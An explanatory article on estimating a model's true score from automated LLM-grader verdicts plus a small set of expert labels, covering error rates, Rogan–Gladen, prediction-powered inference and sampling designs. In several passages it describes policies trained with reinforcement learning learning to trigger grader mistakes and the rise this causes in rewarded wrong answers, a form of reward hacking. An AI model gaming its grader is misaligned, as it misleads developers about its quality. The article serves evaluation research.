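# Checking and Correcting Automated Graders with Small Sets of Expert Labels

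## What a grader, a trusted set and a gold label are

A grader is an AI model that judges the outputs of another AI model. For example, it might read a chatbot's answer to a medical question and judge it correct or incorrect. Developers use these verdicts to report how good a model is, and increasingly to train it. Graders make mistakes, and to estimate how many, developers usually have human experts label a small sample of the same outputs and compare those labels with the grader's verdicts. The labeled sample is called a trusted set, and the expert verdict on each item is a gold label. The model being graded is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions, which here are the words of an answer. A grader is also called an LLM judge (LLM stands for "large language model"), a verifier or an autograder, and a trusted set is also called a golden set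 or a calibration set.

### Why models grade models

Many outputs need no grader, because ordinary software can compare a number with an answer key or run a program against a suite of tests. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, recommends such checks wherever possible because they are fast, cheap and reproducible. But they are also brittle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce published research, partly because the checking code marked "96.12" wrong when the key had "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

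An essay or a research report has no answer key to grade it against. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) faced this problem when evaluating chat assistants in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Most of their questions had no reference answer, so a rule-based program could hardly assess the replies, and older metrics that measure an output's similarity to a reference text were no use either. They tried GPT-4 as the judge instead, and it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

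The alternative is to pay experts for every verdict. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, call expert graders the gold standard, and count their cost among the main bottlenecks in evaluation. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 gold labels, each on whether an AI output met one stated requirement. The work took about 500 person-hours, or twelve minutes a label. By contrast, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, estimated that Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive model with downloadable weights, can grade 96,000 answers to health questions in about 14 hours on one H100 chip. An expert who spent twelve minutes on each would need 19,200 hours. (The comparison is rough. Peng and colleagues' annotators had much longer outputs to read, and two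 groups labeled everything independently.)

So a model grades all the outputs, and experts grade a small share of them. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) officially advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

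### How a verdict becomes a score or a reward

To report a score, the evaluator runs the grader on all the policy's outputs and publishes the fraction the grader accepts, called the raw pass rate.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt. The grader's verdict on each answer is converted to a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with above-average reward more likely. In the simplest case, an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models this way on short factual questions, with a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know". Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, point out that GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including answers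 it accepts by mistake.

For longer answers, developers often break quality down into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The grader gives a yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum divided by the maximum possible score. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt had its own rubric of 7 to 20 items. If a rubric has a five-point criterion and a three-point one, an answer that meets only the five-point criterion should earn a reward of 5/8. If the grader wrongly credits the other criterion, the answer earns 1, and training pushes the policy toward more answers like it.

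### The two error rates

Suppose experts label 200 of a policy's answers and find 120 correct and 80 wrong. The grader judges the same 200 answers without seeing the labels.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: correct | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Experts: wrong | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the probability that the grader accepts a correct output, here 108 out of 120, or 0.90. Specificity is the probability that it rejects a wrong output, here 56 out of 80, or 0.70. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, here 0.30.

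The raw pass rate is 132 out of 200, or 66%, while the true rate is 60%. The grader misjudged 36 answers, but its pass count is only 12 too high because the 12 wrongful rejections cancel half of the 24 wrongful acceptances. If the two kinds of error were equal in number, the raw pass rate would match the true rate despite the misjudged answers.

Youden's J, long used in diagnostic testing, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives 0.60 here. It also equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so this grader accepts correct answers 60 percentage points more often than wrong ones. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader whose verdicts carry no information has a J of 0. For example, a grader that accepts everything has sensitivity 1 and specificity 0, so its J is 0, and it gives every policy a score of 100%. J can also be negative, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser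 and colleagues, 2025) notes that flipping the verdicts would then help.

Many papers instead report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Converted this way, the results for the best graders that Peng and colleagues tested give a J of about 0.89 on research reports (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 0.79 on the records of coding agents at work (GPT-5.4). Llama-3.1-8B, a small and older model, had a J of 0.03 on the reports. Qwen3.6 Max Preview had a J on coding of about 0.60, the same as the example grader in the table, so the example is mediocre by the standards of mid-2026 but realistic.

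All of this assumes the gold labels are correct. But experts make mistakes, and when they do, the measured sensitivity and false-positive rate describe the grader's agreement with the annotator rather than with the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point formally.

### Which way the raw pass rate errs

The same grader flatters some policies and shortchanges others. If a share *t* of a policy's answers is truly correct, the grader accepts 0.90 of that share and 0.30 of the rest:

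raw pass rate = 0.90 × *t* + 0.30 × (1 − *t*) = 0.30 + 0.60 × *t*

| True accuracy | Raw pass rate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | +22 |
| 40% | 54% | +14 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

A weak policy produces mostly wrong answers, and the grader accepts 30% of them, so the score is too high. When a strong policy is graded, most of the mistakes are correct answers being rejected, so the score is too low. At the crossover, the two kinds of mistake are equally frequent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses these same error rates as an example and gives the general formula for the crossover, which is the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. Here that is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. A stricter grader with the two rates swapped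 (sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.90) would have its crossover at 25% and would understate the accuracy of almost any policy worth testing.

The grader also shrinks differences between policies. Policies that are truly 40% and 60% accurate score 54% and 66%, so a true gap of 20 points is measured as 12. Collot and colleagues derive the general result that the grader multiplies every true difference by J. The ranking stays the same if the grader errs at the same rates on both policies' answers, but those rates can differ. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate, though the study had too little data to establish that the models were favoring their own answers.

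A grader's error rates also depend on its instructions, not just on the model that does the grading. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) held the answers constant and varied only the mix of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the worked examples in the grader's prompt. A skew toward "yes" raised measured accuracy on NExT-QA, a benchmark of questions about videos, by 26.8 points, while an equal skew toward "no" left the grader close to the human consensus. A reader who saw only the two benchmark scores would have wrongly concluded that the model being graded had improved greatly.

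J matters in training for much the same reason. With the error rates of the example, a wrong answer earns 0.30 on average and a correct one 0.90. The algorithm compares answers with one another, so the 0.30 that both receive cancels out and the difference, J, sets the strength of the training signal. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the policy learns when J is positive, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. This holds when the grader's errors are random among correct answers and random among wrong answers. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger do more damage than J would suggest.

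### Three jobs for a trusted set

Developers use trusted sets to correct a reported average, to decide whether a grader is fit for use, and to monitor a grader while a policy trains against it. A set that works well for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

To correct an average, the evaluator measures the grader's errors on the trusted set and removes their effect from the raw pass rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference are two ways to do this. The trusted set therefore has to resemble the outputs under evaluation, at least in the respects that the chosen method relies on, but often it doesn't. Lee and colleagues note that the set is fixed once experts have labeled it, while new outputs keep arriving, possibly with a different share of correct answers. Such a mismatch is called distribution shift.

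Deciding whether a grader is fit for use requires enough of both right and wrong answers. A random sample of 200 answers from a policy that is right 95% of the time will contain only about ten wrong ones, so the grader's verdict on a single wrong answer moves the measured specificity by about ten points. That sample could still be used to correct the policy's average tolerably well, but it would provide very little evidence of whether the grader can recognize a wrong answer.

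A very bad grader can be spotted quickly. In *PROBE* (2026), which trained a model to audit whether AI agents follow their rules, human annotators checked a grader's verdicts on 207 items. The annotators agreed with one another almost perfectly, but the grader's agreement with them was near chance. It flagged 159 of the items as violations.

A grader that passes such a check may not be the best one to train with. Plesner and colleagues measured how well candidate graders agreed with a panel of three frontier models, which stood in for experts, and then trained policies against the candidates. GPT oss 20B agreed with the panel better than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37 on a set of health questions, while the policy trained with Grok scored 0.46. Agreement was still useful for spotting very weak graders.

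Checking a grader during training is harder because the outputs change in response to the grader. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, points out that a grader can agree with people on ordinary behavior and fail on exactly the behavior that training drives the policy toward. A grader's error rates can change a lot even without any training against it. Gupta and Joshi cite one whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers got stronger. If the specificity of the grader in the 200-answer table fell to 0.17 while its sensitivity stayed at 0.90, J would drop from 0.60 to 0.07, but the old trusted set would still give 0.60. Someone therefore has to keep checking fresh outputs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did so every 25 training steps, again with a panel of three frontier models,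 since experts could hardly have kept up.

Checking a grader on fresh outputs may not be enough if the evaluator measures only averages. Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B on 750 questions. Twelve of these asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia, and the model had answered them correctly. Yue and Vance changed only the grader's verdicts on those twelve answers, which they set by hand. They then tested the trained model on new questions about former states that it had been able to answer before training. It refused to answer 5% of them if the grader had accepted all twelve answers, and 90% if the grader had rejected them all. The twelve questions were 1.6% of the training set, so a random trusted set of 200 would contain about three like them, too few to have much effect on the grader's measured sensitivity. An evaluator could therefore correct the average accurately and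 find the grader fit for use by ordinary standards, yet still end up with a model that refuses most questions of one kind.

### The kinds of evidence

Mathematics can partly answer whether small trusted sets can do these jobs. A proof can show that a correction removes the bias if the grader errs at the same rates on the trusted set as elsewhere, but checking whether it does takes data. The oldest practical experience comes from crowdsourcing, where employers mixed questions with known answers into the work of paid strangers. It offers evidence of how well such checks hold up when workers have a motive to get around them, though those workers were people, not models. Studies that compare graders with experts measure error rates, but only for particular tasks and for models that soon go out of date. Only controlled training experiments can show that a grader's mistakes caused a change in the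 policy, and most of them use small models. Observing trusted sets in everyday use reveals leaks and decay that nobody designed an experiment to find, but usually doesn't establish the cause.

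## Estimating a true score from a few expert labels and many grader verdicts

The mathematics for correcting a grader's score is much older than language models. Survey statisticians have long used two-phase sampling, measuring everything roughly and a small random subsample carefully. A forester might estimate the timber on every plot by eye, then measure the trees on a few randomly chosen plots. The difference estimator averages all the rough figures, then adds the average difference (careful minus rough) on the measured plots. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Both methods apply to graders with little change.

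This section uses the 200-answer table as its example. Experts found 60% of the answers correct and the grader accepted 66%, with a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.70 and a J of 0.60. Suppose the grader then judges 10,000 more answers from the same policy, which no expert has read, and accepts 70%. The task is to estimate what share of the policy's answers is truly correct.

### Undoing the grader's error rates

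The example grader's raw pass rate was 0.30 + 0.60 × *t*, where *t* is the share of answers that are truly correct. For any grader, one minus the specificity takes the place of the 0.30 and J that of the 0.60. Solving for *t* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*t* = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

For the 10,000 answers this is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 66.7%.

With exactly known error rates, the only remaining uncertainty would come from the luck of drawing those particular 10,000 answers. But the specificity here rests on just 80 wrong answers. If it were really 0.65 the corrected score would be 64%, and if it were 0.75 the score would be 69%. Lee and colleagues therefore combine three sources of error in the variance of the estimate (the variance is the square of its typical error):

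variance = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (1 − *t*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *t*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁ ] / J²

Here *p* is the raw pass rate, *N* is the number of answers that only the grader has judged, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the trusted set. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance to either side of the estimate. Intervals built this way would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. In the example, the interval is 66.7% ± 8.3 percentage points.

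Much of the increase in variance comes from dividing by J², which multiplies the variance by 2.8 when J is 0.60 and by 25 when J is 0.20. The formula can also give impossible estimates, such as a true accuracy of −8% for a raw pass rate of 25%, which users would replace with zero.

For small trusted sets, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to calculate each error rate, which gives 66.9% ± 8.5 in the example. They simulated a grader with these error rates, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels. The adjusted interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried. The usual interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except near the accuracy at which the grader's two kinds of mistake cancel.

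### Adding back the average error

Prediction-powered inference skips the error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the grader's average over the new answers and add the average amount by which the experts differed from the grader on the trusted set:

PPI estimate = raw pass rate on the new answers + average of (expert − grader) on the trusted set

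On the trusted set, the experts marked 60% of answers correct and the grader accepted 66%, so the grader's rate was 6 points too high. Subtracting those 6 points from 70% gives an estimate of 64%. For averages, including percentages like this one, PPI is the difference estimator from survey sampling, as the paper acknowledges. The paper extended the method to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with any kind of machine-learning model supplying the automated measurements.

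The estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is. Over many repetitions, the first term averages to the grader's mean verdict and the second to the true accuracy minus that mean, so the grader's mean cancels. If the experts accepted 60% of their sample and the grader accepted everything, the estimate would be 100% + (60% − 100%) = 60%, the same as the experts' figure. If the grader tossed a coin for each verdict, the estimate would still be correct on average.

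The cancellation requires the grader's mean to be the same on the trusted answers as on the new ones, so the trusted set has to be a random sample of the population that the new answers come from. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, add that the model making the predictions must not have learned from the labeled data. If a developer rewrites the grader's instructions until it does well on the 200 answers, the measured error will be smaller than the error on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues call both conditions largely untestable from the data alone, and advise practitioners to justify them by the study's design.

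Being unbiased doesn't make an estimate precise. The 95% interval for PPI is

estimate ± 1.96 × √( variance of (expert − grader)/*n* + variance of the grader's verdicts/*N* )

where *n* is the size of the trusted set. The experts and the grader disagreed on 36 of the 200 answers, which gives the differences a variance of 0.176, and the margin comes to 5.9 points. The 200 labels alone give 60.0% ± 6.8, so the grader has helped a little. A coin-tossing grader would have done harm, because the disagreements would have had a variance of about 0.49 and the margin would have grown to 9.8 points. With few labels relative to graded answers, PPI is worse than ignoring the grader whenever the variance of the grader's verdicts exceeds twice their covariance with the experts' verdicts. (Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together.)

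### Deciding how far to trust the grader

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed that weakness with a weight, lambda (λ), on the grader's contribution:

PPI++ estimate = expert average + λ × (raw pass rate on the new answers − raw pass rate on the trusted set)

With λ at 0 this is the experts' average and with λ at 1 it is ordinary PPI. The bracket averages zero if the trusted set is a random sample, so any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and the user can choose the one with the least variance:

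λ = covariance of expert and grader verdicts / [ (1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of the grader's verdicts ]

In the example the covariance is 0.144 and the variance 0.224, so λ is 0.144 / (1.02 × 0.224), or about 0.63. The estimate is 60% + 0.63 × 4 points, or 62.5%, with a margin of 5.4 points. (The *PPI++* formula takes the variance from all 10,200 verdicts, which gives a λ of 0.67 and an estimate of 62.7%.)

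When all verdicts are yes or no, the weight is the difference between how often accepted and rejected answers are correct. In the trusted set, 82% of the answers the grader accepted were correct, compared with 18% of those it rejected. An acceptance in place of a rejection should therefore count for roughly 0.64 of a correct answer.

With enough labels, PPI++ is never less precise than the labels alone, since a useless grader gets a weight near zero. With few labels, the error in estimating the weight can cancel the gain in precision. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ is more precise than the labels alone only if the correlation between grader and experts exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.19 for 30 labels and 0.07 for 200. The example grader's correlation with the experts is 0.62, well above both thresholds.

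### Why the estimates differ

All four estimates start from the experts' 60%, but they differ in how they account for the grader accepting 70% of the new answers and only 66% of the trusted set.

| Method | Weight on the 4-point gap | Estimate | 95% margin (points) | Labels needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 60.0% | ±6.8 | 370 |
| PPI++ | 0.63 | 62.5% | ±5.4 | 230 |
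| PPI | 1 | 64.0% | ±5.9 | 280 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 66.7% | ±8.3 | 590 |

The last column assumes the same error rates and the same 10,000 graded answers. Rogan–Gladen fits into the table because its estimate can be rewritten as the experts' average plus the gap divided by J. Here J is 0.60, so the gap is multiplied by 1/0.60, or 1.67.

If both sets of answers are random samples from the same policy, the 4-point gap is due to chance. Gaps of this size are not rare, since the pass rate on 200 answers has a standard error of 3.3 points. PPI++ uses the gap to correct for chance in the experts' sample. The trusted set happened to contain slightly too few answers that the grader passes, so it probably also contained slightly too few correct ones, and the 60% should go up a bit. PPI moves the estimate by the whole gap, which is too much for a grader that is often wrong. Rogan–Gladen moves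 it by 6.7 points, because it assumes that a grader with a J of 0.60 shrinks every real difference to 60% of its size.

That reasoning would be right if the policy's accuracy had changed between the two sets. Rogan–Gladen uses only the two error rates from the trusted set and ignores that 60% of a random sample was correct, so its interval is wider than the one from the labels alone. As the weight on the grader's contribution rises from zero, the variance falls to a minimum at 0.63, then rises again, and above 1.26 it exceeds the variance from the labels alone. PPI's weight of 1 is below that threshold, while Rogan–Gladen's weight of 1.67 is well above it.

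Discarding the experts' 60% helps when that figure no longer applies, for example when the trusted set comes from an older policy. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen because it stays valid when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same. A later section examines whether they do. The choice between 62.5% and 66.7% therefore depends on how the developer collected the 200 answers, which the table of counts doesn't show.

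The raw pass rate of 70% would have a margin of error of only 0.9 points because it averages 10,000 verdicts, but it is above the entire PPI++ interval. More verdicts from the same grader would shrink the margin further without bringing the estimate closer to the true score.

### How the estimators compare in theory and on real votes

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples, and proved how several estimators compare with it. For yes-or-no verdicts, three estimators reach this limit: PPI++ with the best weight; an estimator that replaces each verdict with the chance that the answer is correct (82% or 18% in the example); and maximum likelihood, which picks the accuracy and error rates that make the observed counts most probable. PPI has a higher variance,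 and Rogan–Gladen's is higher still unless the grader is perfect. If the grader gives scores instead of verdicts, a single weight may not be enough to reach the limit, so Chen and colleagues fit a curve that gives the expected expert score for each grader score.

In one set of simulations with 2,000 items, 20 to 200 of them labeled, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6 (J = 0.2), Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

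They also tried the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They took three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, each with 414 to 494 votes, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders, and gave each method only a random tenth of the votes. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and its equivalents, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, which covers most of the possible range from 0 to 1. In some pairings, the uncorrected interval never contained the true rate.

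These graders were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 revealed votes alone would have given an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the graders seem to have saved no labels here. The results support the ranking of the correction methods, but they don't support using graders this poor.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied PPI++ to a shopping-search benchmark to estimate what share of the top four results is relevant. With human labels for 30 queries and Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000, the standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 labeled queries would have achieved alone. Sonnet's judgments on the 60,000 queries cost $946, but using only 3,000 queries gave nearly the same result, which suggests that most of that money added little precision. In the PPI formula,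 the term containing *N* is close to zero once *N* is about a hundred times *n*. The remaining error comes from disagreement between the grader and the experts, which only more labels or a better grader can reduce.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can also beat expert labels alone, but only with a good grader. Lee and colleagues derive the condition for a grader that has equal sensitivity and specificity and can judge any number of answers. Both rates must exceed about 0.854 even in the most favorable case, where the policy being scored is right half the time. When both rates are 0.90, the correction beats using the same labels to score the policy directly if its true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. Outside that range, the average of the expert labels is already so stable that the noisy correction makes the estimate worse.

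### How many labels to buy

Before seeing any results, an evaluator usually has to decide how many expert labels to collect. Power analysis is a way to calculate how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) extends it to PPI++. When graded answers are plentiful, using the grader's verdicts reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between those verdicts and the experts' labels.

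For yes-or-no verdicts, that correlation can be calculated from the policy's expected accuracy and the grader's sensitivity and specificity. With an accuracy of 0.60, the example grader's pass rate is 0.66 and the covariance is 0.90 × 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.66, or 0.144. Squaring this and dividing by the product of the two variances (0.24 and 0.224) gives a squared correlation of 0.385, so the grader reduces the number of labels needed by about 38%. For an 80% chance of detecting that a policy differs by ten points from a fixed target, using the usual 5% significance test, an evaluator needs 189 labels without the grader, or 117 with PPI++ and 10,000 graded answers.

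To compare two policies, the evaluator can have both answer the same questions and analyze the difference in scores on each question. The number of expert labels needed then depends on how well the grader's differences correlate with the experts' differences. This correlation can be high even if the grader is mediocre on each policy alone, or low even if the grader looks good, so sensitivity and specificity measured on single answers aren't enough to determine how many labels the comparison needs.

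With Rogan–Gladen, the mix of labels matters as well as the number, because wrong answers determine the specificity and correct ones the sensitivity. When the error rates are small, Lee and colleagues find that the interval is shortest at about

wrong answers / correct answers = (1/*p* − 1) × √( false-positive rate / false-negative rate )

With the example's pass rate of 70%, this gives a ratio of 0.74, or 85 wrong answers and 115 correct ones, which is close to the 80 and 120 that the random sample had already supplied. At a pass rate of 30%, the best split would be about 160 wrong and 40 correct. They suggest starting with ten labels of each kind, estimating the error rates, and then dividing the rest of the budget accordingly. But nobody knows which answers are wrong until an expert has read them, so the plan suits developers who can draw on answers that experts have already labeled, or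 who can write wrong ones as needed.

PPI also requires the trusted set to be a random sample, which it no longer is if the developer chooses the mix of correct and wrong answers. If the developer had picked 100 of each and the grader had made errors at the same rates, the experts' average would be 50% and the grader's 60%. PPI would then estimate the true accuracy at 60%, four points lower than before, only because the mix changed.

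Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels give an interval less than ten points wide with these error rates and a raw pass rate of 30%. This case is easy because the grader would accept 30% of a policy's answers even if all of them were wrong, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. Even so, their formula gives a width of about 13 points with 100 answers of each kind, and getting below ten takes around 185 of each. In the 10,000-answer example, the interval from 200 labels is 17 points wide.

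### Choosing which answers to label

An evaluator can also use the grader's verdicts to choose which answers to send to the experts. In stratified sampling, the evaluator groups the answers by the grader's score, randomly samples each group in proportion to its size, and averages the expert labels, weighting each group by its share of all the answers.

A grader that gives only yes-or-no verdicts divides the answers into two groups. Of the 10,000 answers, the evaluator would label 140 accepted and 60 rejected ones. If 82% of the labeled accepted answers and 18% of the labeled rejected ones proved correct, as in the trusted set, the estimate would be about 62.6% ± 5.3, almost the same as the PPI++ result. No correction could improve on this estimate, because the grader gave every answer within a group the same verdict.

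Much the same holds for graders that give finer scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of human preference judgments, along with human checks on whether 19 question-answering systems had supported their answers with the evidence they cited. The study hid the human labels, let each procedure select a quarter of them to reveal, and compared the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true score). Random sampling without score groups gave an error 7–62% higher than sampling from ten groups in the preference data, and up to three times as high for the question-answering systems. With ten groups, even the best possible linear correction, with its weights calculated from the hidden labels, reduced the error by only 1–5%. Correction and stratification use mostly the same information, so an evaluator who has stratified well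 can just average the labels.

Using too many groups can worsen the estimate. When 100 labels were split across four task categories with ten groups each, 30 of the 40 groups received only two labels each, and five groups per category worked better.

The evaluator can also depart from proportional shares by using Neyman allocation, a classical rule from survey sampling. It gives each group labels in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of the experts' verdicts within it. If experts would find every answer in a group wrong, two labels there are as informative as fifty. The standard deviation is unknown before labeling, so Liu and colleagues tried estimating it from the grader's confidence. This halved the error for one system but raised it by 72% for another. In the second case, the grader was almost certain of the answers in its top group, so the rule cut that group's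 share from 25 labels to five, but experts accepted only 77% of those answers. Making the grader's confidence more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 cases, while making it less extreme reduced the error in 20.

Another option is to use some of the labels as a pilot to estimate the spread. A cautious version of this beat allocation by the grader's confidence for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems. In the preference data, however, it beat the score-only reference (proportional allocation or another method that didn't use the grader's confidence) in just one of eight cases. In the question-answering data, ordinary 95% intervals from this approach contained the true score only 88–94% of the time, because the pilot labels influenced which items were labeled next.

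Fisch and Maynez (2024) combine the two approaches in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* by applying PPI within each group. They expect this to help most when the grader is much more accurate on some kinds of answer than on others, because a single weight would then give the grader's verdicts too much influence in one group and too little in another.

Active labeling decides item by item whether to ask an expert. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) send experts the items the model is unsure about and rely on its predictions for the rest. To avoid bias, the evaluator gives every item a known chance of selection and divides each measured error by that chance. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) extends the method to statistics computed over pairs or larger groups of items. Its procedure makes each item's chance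 of selection proportional to the model's uncertainty about it, then mixes in an equal chance for every item.

Blending greatly reduces how far one grader mistake can move the estimate. With 200 labels for 10,000 answers, the average chance of selection is 2%. An answer on which the grader seems twenty times surer than average gets a chance of 0.1%, so if the evaluator selects it, the grader's error on it counts 1,000 times. One confident mistake would then move the estimated accuracy by ten percentage points. Averaging that 0.1% with the equal chance of 2% raises it to about 1%, and the same mistake would move the estimate by about one point.

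*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes how poor uncertainty scores lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses this by learning from the data how the chance of labeling an item should depend on the model's uncertainty. These methods may still not be worth the effort. Liu and colleagues adapted a robust active method to their question-answering data. It beat a version that gave every item an equal chance of being labeled for 18 of 19 systems, but it beat plain stratified sampling for only four. They recommend starting with proportional samples from score groups and a weighted average of the labels, and adding anything else only if it improves on that baseline.

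### Putting limits on the grader's errors

With very few labels, an estimator can settle on error rates that the grader is unlikely to have. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) address this with constrained maximum likelihood. Their method finds the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that best fit all the counts while keeping the error rates within bounds. The bounds for each rate are the range in which it lies with 75% probability, given the labels in the trusted set.

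In the running example, unconstrained maximum likelihood gives an accuracy of 62.5%, a sensitivity of 0.915 and a specificity of 0.66. Under these estimates, the higher pass rate on the new answers comes partly from a better policy and partly from a grader that is more lenient than the 200 labels suggested. The bounds would be roughly 0.86 to 0.92 for sensitivity and 0.64 to 0.75 for specificity, and both estimates fall within them, so the constraint has no effect. At a raw pass rate of 75%, the constraint would start to change the estimates, and more of the rise would have to come from the policy.

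Narrower bounds make the estimate less variable but risk biasing it. Fixing the rates at exactly 0.90 and 0.70 would give an accuracy of about 66% with a margin of 1.5 points, but that margin would be too small because 200 labels can't determine the error rates so precisely. Shen and colleagues show that if the fixed values are wrong, the bias remains however much data is added, while the advantage in variance shrinks. The constrained method therefore does better with few labels and worse with many. Their proof covers only fixed values, not bounds calculated from the same labels that the estimator then reuses, which is how the method works in practice.

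In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the constrained method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and other unstratified methods. Adding about one label for every ten would give a similar improvement. A version that groups answers by the grader's confidence and sets separate bounds for each group had up to about 30% lower error than the strongest competing method, mostly when labels were scarce.

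## How much a small trusted set can save, and when correction misleads

The grader in the running example reduces the number of expert labels needed by about 38%, and having it judge more answers would hardly improve on that. A cleverer formula would not help much either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved an upper limit on what any unbiased correction can save. They express the savings as a multiplier, which is the number of labels an evaluator without a grader would need for the same precision, divided by the number needed with one. Even with unlimited graded answers,

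multiplier ≤ 1 / (1 − squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth)

In the example, the squared correlation is about 0.385, so the multiplier is at most 1.63, and 200 labels can give an estimate as precise as 325 labels would give alone. With 10,000 graded answers, the 200 labels are equivalent to about 320. A multiplier of two would require a squared correlation of 0.5, and a multiplier of ten would require 0.9.

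The proof covers every unbiased estimator that uses only the verdicts and the labels. It doesn't cover methods that also use the content of the questions, or methods that accept some bias to reduce variance, such as constrained maximum likelihood.

### Why the limit is two for strong policies

New models are often better than the models that grade them. Dorner and colleagues describe this as the case where the grader's agreement, the share of its verdicts that match the truth, is no higher than the policy's true score. If agreement is also at least 50%, the squared correlation cannot exceed 0.5, so the multiplier cannot exceed two.

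To see why, take a policy that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. A grader that accepts everything makes 100 mistakes and provides no information. Suppose another grader also makes 100 mistakes but catches some of the wrong answers. It must reject one correct answer for each wrong one it catches, so half of its rejections are false alarms. At best, it rejects 200 answers, including all 100 wrong ones. Even this best case leaves 56% of the original variance, for a multiplier of 1.8.

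The example grader shows the same effect. In the table, the grader's sensitivity stays at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.70, and only the policy's accuracy changes.

| Policy's true accuracy | Grader's agreement | Squared correlation | 200 labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 0.39 | 325 |
| 80% | 86% | 0.34 | 301 |
| 90% | 88% | 0.24 | 264 |
| 95% | 89% | 0.15 | 236 |

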